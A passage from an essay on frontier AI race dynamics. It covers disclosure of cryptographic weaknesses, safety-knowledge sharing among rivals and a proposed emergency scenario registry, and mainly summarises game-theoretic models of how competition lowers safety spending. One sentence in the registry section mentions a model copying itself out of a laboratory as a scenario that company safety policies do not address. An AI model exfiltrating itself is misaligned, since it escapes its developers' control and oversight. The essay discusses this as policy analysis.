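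Shafi Goldwasser's article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues against slowing down. Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a Turing Award winner, welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two laboratories, which cite her article in their statement, have their own interest in avoiding a pause.

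Her argument is strong against the claim that a pause would keep the weaknesses hidden for good, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. It is weaker as an argument against a short pause. A method that nobody has worked out cannot be stolen, and every month before an adversary finds it gives defenders another month to replace the old cryptography. The value of a pause depends on how far behind the adversary is and how quickly defenders can make the replacement.

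The laboratories and the government did share part of what they knew. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. A bank can follow that advice without learning how the attack works, so the warning can be a global public good while the method stays secret. But VandeHei reports that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. People worldwide depend on the same cryptography, and one government, consulting a few of its own companies, largely decided when they would hear of the problem.

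### What rivals can share at little risk

Companies do share some safety knowledge. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). A year later, the two joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Neither step required much sacrifice, because the tests used models that were already available to the public and a general warning about cyberattacks doesn't reveal any company's methods.

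The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities aims to identify more knowledge of this kind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Several work for competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The document calls research and information that developers can share with very little risk to themselves "areas of mutual interest". It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing to sell aircraft.

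For this idea the Consensus draws on work by Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford and colleagues. It cites them for three areas in which rivals could cooperate:

- some verification mechanisms, which let a party show that it is keeping a commitment
- standards for managing risk
- evaluations of risk.

Bengio and colleagues add carefully defined risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which a developer must act. One company can tell another that it would treat substantial help with cyberattacks as unacceptable without revealing anything about how to build a model. Bengio and colleagues also want hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are honouring commitments without exposing proprietary information. Such hardware could reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking that arose over METR's assessment.

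The Consensus makes a possibly large exception for sensitive intellectual property. Evaluations are on the list, but METR's assessment was an evaluation and Anthropic still withheld much of the evidence. Rivals can probably share the design of a test more easily than the internal data needed to interpret its results. Some designs are harder to share than others, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information about making one.

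Sharing more safety knowledge would solve only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

### Preparing together for failures

Developers also have to decide what to do if their precautions fail. The leading ones publish safety policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will require if they find them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together in an emergency. For example, the policies contain no explicit trigger or procedure for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself further,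 so each organisation would have to guess how the others would respond.

Mengesha traces the gap to a collective action problem. Preparation benefits many people, but the organisations that prepare have to slow their development, limit their products or pay for emergency capacity they may never use. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, since a published trigger for action limits what managers can do later and weakens the company's bargaining position with regulators and competitors.

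As a remedy, the paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, organisations could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Those with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing resources.

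Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha acknowledges that AI is harder to fit into such a system because its failures are less clearly bounded. The nuclear and health regimes also had decades to learn from experience.

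Mengesha supports the argument with laboratory games about climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when they do not know how much is enough. The games only partly support a registry, where developers would learn each other's plans but not where the danger begins. The cryptography case is closer to the proposal. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and plans filed in advance might have prepared them for it.

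A registry could also do harm if officials mistook a filed plan for real preparation, or if companies filed plans they could not or would not carry out. Mengesha recognises both dangers but argues against waiting for a perfect system. He considers a global registry unrealistic while states distrust each other, and suggests starting within single countries, among groups of laboratories, or between close partners such as the United States and Britain. With an American and British registry, both governments would still have to guess how Chinese developers would respond to an emergency.

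## How a race lowers spending on safety

A developer that has a good safety method may still choose not to use it, because testing and repairs take time and a rival could finish first. Several groups of researchers have modelled this choice, and in all their models a race can push safety below the level the racers themselves would like. The models differ on when this happens and what would help.

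### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first true AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
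4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions have no effect on the risk.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the loss a team feels when a rival wins. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same set-up to companies. It suggests that a company's enmity might be lower than 1 because coming first may not be worth much more than coming second, and because a disaster could damage the wider economy.

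Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by D = 0.3 (Δ in the paper) and that e = 0.5. If both choose total safety, the leader wins and gets 1, while the second team gets 0.5. But the second team can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. It then wins, and its AI has almost a 70 per cent chance of working, so its expected payoff is almost 0.7. The leader can retake first place by cutting its own safety a little, the second team can respond with another cut, and so on.

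To find where the cuts end, let s be the leader's safety level. The second team has to go below s − D to win, so winning is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up once

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or total safety if D is at least as large as e. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. With e = 1, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. The risk also rises as the leader's advantage, D, shrinks. With D = 0.05, it is 90 per cent even if e is 0.5.

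This is a collective action problem when e = 0.5. The race leaves the leader with 0.6 and the second team with 0.3, while total safety would give them 1 and 0.5. Both could gain from an agreement, but the second team could gain more by breaking it. When e = 1, the second team gets nothing whether the teams race or play safe, so it has no reason to sign unless the leader compensates it. The races with the most enmity are therefore the most dangerous and the hardest to end by agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity in advance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

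### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. They thought the last case described AI research at the time, because organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The case without any information shows most simply why extra teams add danger. If all the teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

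s = µ/(en)

A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the dangers of its own AI. "Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0, where its victory is certain to cause a disaster, and 1, where its victory carries no risk. Suppose that no team knows its own capability or its rivals', that capability varies over the same range as safety (µ = 1), and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1). In a race between two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and in a race between five, each chooses 0.2.

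The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. A higher µ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | µ | e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

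Going from two teams to five raises the risk everywhere in the table. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, it falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Depending on µ and e, knowing every team's capability can be riskier than knowing only their own, as in the first row, or safer, as in the third. When teams know every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader can see that it has to skimp on safety. When each team knows only its own, the danger comes from a team that knows it is weak, and such a team can win only if all the others are weak too.

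If this result applied widely, it would count against the openness that many people want from AI developers. For example, an outside evaluator might make the race more dangerous by publishing how capable each company's models are.

### Decisive races

The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their model has two states, each with a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

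exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance makes winning much more likely. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 50 per cent of the time if m = 0, 57 per cent if m = 1, 86 per cent if m = 6 and more than 99 per cent if m = 20. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works. By that reasoning, a race to train a larger model with known methods would be more decisive than a race to find a new kind of AI.

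Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they find they are nearly level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the danger from nearly level states outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, the states are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. This is because states that know they are level have much less to gain from cutting corners once luck plays a larger part, so they become more careful faster than states that have to guess where they stand.

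The threshold of 6 is specific to that example, and the paper calls decisiveness difficult to quantify, so nobody can look up which side of the threshold frontier AI is on. The original warning therefore has to be narrowed. Evidence that one developer is far ahead could calm a race, while evidence that two are level could make it worse, especially if the next step depends mostly on scale.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union showed what it could do by launching Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite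 within four months. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they show how fast the two countries raced more clearly than how much safety they gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed a second assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, safety becomes a public good to which both states contribute, and each contributes less. When neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and both states' precautions count equally, their safety levels fall by up to half.

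### Careless developers that move faster

Teams in these models can choose any safety level. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead gave developers two options, following safety procedures or ignoring them, and simulated which behaviour would spread. 100 virtual developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Some always follow the procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

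Unsafe developers move faster, by a factor s that is 1.5 in the main example, and spend nothing on safety. But with probability p they suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If others discover their conduct in any round, the developers also earn nothing in that round.

The outcome depends on how far away the final prize is. If it is near, it dwarfs anything that developers can earn along the way. Ignoring those smaller earnings, and counting the prize per round of a safe race as 1, the average payoffs for s = 1.5 are:

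| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe developers share the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it earns 1.5 times as much per round unless a disaster occurs. Two unsafe developers also finish early, but they share the prize.

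If p is 60 per cent, an unsafe developer gets 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two safe developers would get 0.5 each. If p is 70 per cent, the payoffs for being unsafe fall to 0.45 and 0.225, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching its rival. Unsafe conduct still spreads because a safe developer loses so much when its rival is unsafe.

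Developers as a group do better with safety when p > 1 − 1/s, but imitation leads them to safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Above it, developers choose safety anyway, and below it, the group gains more from speed than it loses from disasters. With more than two teams in each race, the upper threshold rises and the dilemma zone grows. Developers that copy their rival's last move don't change this outcome, because an unsafe rival needs only a small head start to take the prize.

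Developers can also choose too much safety when the prize is distant and they depend mainly on what they earn each round. Han and colleagues set the market at 4 per round and the cost of safety at 1. Suppose that others detect an unsafe developer half the time and that p is 20 per cent. Two unsafe developers would average 1.2 each per round, and two safe ones would average 1. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one averages only 0.96, because it loses the whole market whenever others detect it. Both therefore choose safety even though both would earn more without it, and Han and colleagues conclude that society should encourage them to take more risks.

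That advice depends on who counts as society, and the model includes only the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for a near prize when a disaster also harms the other racers, but their analysis still leaves out people outside the race. If a disaster would harm those people too, safety is better for society at a lower p than the model indicates, and the dilemma zone starts below 33 per cent. Frontier developers also do not fit neatly into either time scale, because they sell each new model while working toward something much more valuable.

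### The same resources split among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

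In the model, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but firms race anyway. They do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda explained in an article from the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). If the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent without a certain firm and 32 per cent with it, that firm would avoid only two percentage points of risk by staying out, and would give up its whole chance of winning.

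Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps to explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would let each firm be careful without falling behind. That explanation is plausible, though a large company might also ask for rules because they would burden its smaller competitors more.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A government that restricted computing power could therefore slow a concentrated industry but make it more dangerous.

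Armstrong and colleagues also favoured mergers between teams in most situations. Gan (2026) found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. The three models give this result for similar reasons, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. They also leave out the usual drawbacks of having few competitors, such as higher prices and concentrated power.

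Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about promises. They argue that if a firm can credibly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too. Something similar happens in the race between two teams with D = 0.3 and e = 0.5. If the leader binds itself to total safety, the second team can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 40 to about 30 per cent. The promise would help everyone except the leader, which would lose first place and see its payoff drop from 0.6 to about 0.35.

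### When care pays

These models share assumptions that may make races look worse than they are. One is that whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that latecomers can benefit from building on the leader's research, seeing what customers want and waiting until the regulations are clear. Another assumption is that the race has a finish line. AI development may not have one, although companies in an endless race would still hurry if they were close together. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci found in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can cause delay as well as haste, because a company may hold back its own system to learn from a rival's experience.

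In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team also chooses its safety level only once. Real companies interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues argue that this makes cooperation easier, partly because companies can earn each other's trust early. Developers have further reasons to slow down in models where they can change speed during the race and a disaster destroys every rival's stake.

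The third assumption is that safety work always slows a company down and brings it nothing in return. One objection is that customers want safe products. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its clients' data, so a careful developer could win its business. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety.

Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They say a company has good reason to be careful when buyers can tell how safe a product is and will pay more for safety, when a bad reputation would lose it future business, and when courts or regulators make it pay for the harm it does. They think the most likely reason drug companies behave better than the race models imply is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive.

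They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not be able to measure how dangerous it is. Much of the harm also falls on people who did not buy the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people who appear in AI-generated intimate images without their consent, and adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. Liability is also limited because a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a company that could go bankrupt over a moderate disaster has little extra financial reason to prevent one a thousand times worse.

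The objection is therefore strongest for failures that customers notice and suffer themselves, such as leaked data or unreliable answers. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, which are the main subject of the race models.

Askell and colleagues also show how outside incentives can help companies cooperate. Let p now be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. The company should be careful itself if

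p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a and b are its payoffs from being careful when the rival is careful and when it is not, and c and d are its payoffs from being careless in the same two situations. Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes care more attractive.

In Han and colleagues' game, a 70 per cent chance of disaster gives a = 0.5, b = 0, c = 0.45 and d = 0.225. A company then does better by being careful only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. If a regulator imposed a fine worth 0.1 on careless companies, that threshold would fall to 45 per cent. A modest fine can therefore encourage care considerably, even when it is too small to make care the better choice against a careless rival.

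Companies can try to create such incentives themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which an industry polices its own safety: Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can punish a plant that ignores the inspectors.

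## When the risk of a shared catastrophe slows rivals down

Customers, courts and regulators give a developer reasons to be careful, and so does the risk of a disaster large enough to ruin it along with its rivals. The race models in the previous section included disasters, but in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster was never worse for a team than a bitter enemy's victory. If a disaster can be much worse than that, a developer may slow down out of self-interest, and the race may stop being a prisoner's dilemma.

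Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still get there first, though it is less likely to. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the most hostile version, losing is worth 0. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each state C. Suppose the two are evenly matched, and that a state racing against a paused rival wins about 82 per cent of the time. Their formulas then give one state these payoffs:

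| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, each state does best by matching the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. The game changes type when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9. Both boundaries fall if luck plays a larger part in who wins. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

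Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. People who disagree about which game describes AI may therefore agree about how rivals behave and disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). These statements don't settle whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. It would be more revealing to know whether Google would stay paused if its rivals had stopped and could not start again.

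### Two firms and a safety threshold

Roussel and colleagues' states choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations.
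3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The rate at which disasters occur is called the hazard, and it may rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
4. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α.

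Pacing in this model means moving along the threshold at speed g. To see when it pays, suppose that both firms start at the threshold with profits of 1 and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which is larger than α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk, so each firm is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Each firm is then worth

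1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10 per cent per unit of time in a race and by 5 per cent with pacing. The firms therefore prefer pacing only if the hazard is at least 5 per cent per unit of time. If the unit is a year, a ten-year race at that hazard has a 39 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Firms facing a hazard just below the cutoff would still race and accept almost that much risk, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

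A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down alone. Consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows from 1 to g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. When both firms slow down, each gets part of this back because its rival is advancing more slowly, but a leader that slows alone does not. Slowing down therefore pays only if λ is above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, that cutoff is 15 per cent. The example then has three regions:

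| Hazard per unit of time | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Both firms gain more from speed than they lose from the risk |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Pacing is better for both, but neither gains by slowing for a rival that always races |
| Above 15% | Pacing | A leader would slow down even if its rival did not |

When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race the same value to the firms as the varying hazard does.

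Different levels of risk call for different policies. At low risk, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so they have no collective action problem with each other. Their conflict is with everyone else who would suffer from a disaster, and a government that wanted them to slow down would have to overrule them both. At intermediate risk, both firms would welcome pacing, and assuring each that its rival will also slow down could be enough. At high risk, they may slow down without outside help, although the model has only two firms and both know the hazard.

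Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. Safety research would then encourage restraint as well as reduce the danger directly.

Firms' willingness to slow down also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. If their existing systems are above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause while their profits stop growing. With a hazard of 8 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 2.3 years for safety to catch up. If the wait were longer, they would race on and accept the risk. On this reasoning, rivals are more likely to pace if they start early.

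### What a rival cannot see

At intermediate risk, pacing can last because each firm would respond if the other sped up. But a firm can respond only to what it sees, and AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. During this lag, the rival cannot see the capability, and the capability brings neither profit nor danger.

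A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, where g is the rival's speed as a fraction of full speed and L is the detection lag. If g = 0.5 and the lag is one year, the lead equals six months of progress at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot catch up with a firm already at top speed, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

In the example, with a discount rate of 15 per cent, pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. The lag can be at most about one year if the hazard is 6 per cent, and about three years if it is 8 per cent. Below 5 per cent, pacing fails however short the lag, and at 15 per cent or more it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company.

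*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, reaches a harsher result about delays in learning that a rival has stopped. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, then when one stops the other follows, and the race ends at a definite level of capability. If the news travels too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the risk. Racing forever then becomes self-enforcing, and disaster is certain to happen eventually.

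Faster news can make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster news can then rule out immediate stopping, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Even faster news makes immediate stopping possible again.

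Armstrong and colleagues, and later Emery-Xu and colleagues, warned that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. These results seem to conflict with that warning, but in the earlier models each rival chooses its safety level only once. Here a firm can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. If companies have no way to react to each other's restraint, publishing how capable their models are could make the race more dangerous without encouraging them to slow down.

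### How fast three laboratories would go

The hazard rates in these examples are invented. Gan instead takes numbers from a published scenario and calculates how fast three competing laboratories would go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lower share gives safety research more time before each new level of capability is reached. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

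Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, and some are extreme. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which recommends moving from national to international pacing as early as feasible. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so. The 18 months are therefore built into the model. Its result is the comparison with a common rule, the single research share that would be best for the three laboratories together. Under that rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

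Two forces account for the difference. Laboratories compete for the prize, and a laboratory that speeds up also endangers its rivals' stakes without bearing their losses. Gan calls this second force the hazard externality.

Gan measures their effect by asking how much risk a month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs only 0.25 per cent in discounting, because no laboratory falls behind. It is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory that delays alone loses another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. It also gets only a third of the benefit, because its delay makes all three safer. The benefit to the three together must therefore be

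3 × 2.75% ≈ 8.3%

before it will wait. That is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

The next table removes each force separately. The 37 months in the third row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
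| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that gets only a third of the benefit from waiting needs the total benefit to be three times as large before it gives up some of its chance at the prize.

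If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, and the takeoff period lasts about 48 months by Gan's formula. The contest accounts for 69 per cent of the reduction if Gan removes it before the hazard externality and 20 per cent if he removes it after. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model can no longer reproduce the assumed race, because laboratories would go faster than the assumed pace even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent, but those researchers were not asked to assume a takeoff at full speed, which would presumably raise their estimates.

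In Gan's model, delay is worthwhile only because the laboratories learn from safety research. If they learned nothing from it, slowing down would only expose them to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them.

### One careful laboratory, more laboratories and full openness

One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Restraint by one laboratory does not always slow its rivals. When the laboratories are nearly level, a little restraint by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is large compared with what they keep without it, and to speed up if the prize is small.

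A laboratory that expects this response has little reason to go first, because it would bear the commercial cost while three-quarters of the possible safety gain depended on its rivals.

In these results, adding competitors also shortens the race and raises the risk of catastrophe. Two laboratories take 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk, while three take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk. Four spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months with an 81 per cent risk. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not change with the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

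Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a laboratory win the prize. Any laboratory's research would also move them all forward together, so each would weigh the danger and the benefit of speed in the same proportion as the industry does.

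In practice, openness would fall well short of this. A laboratory that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best work private can still race. Gan also points out that foreign rivals would learn the findings. The model leaves this out, along with criminals, who could use published methods and have no stake in the industry's survival. The result mainly helps explain why laboratories race, and is a poor guide to what they should publish now.

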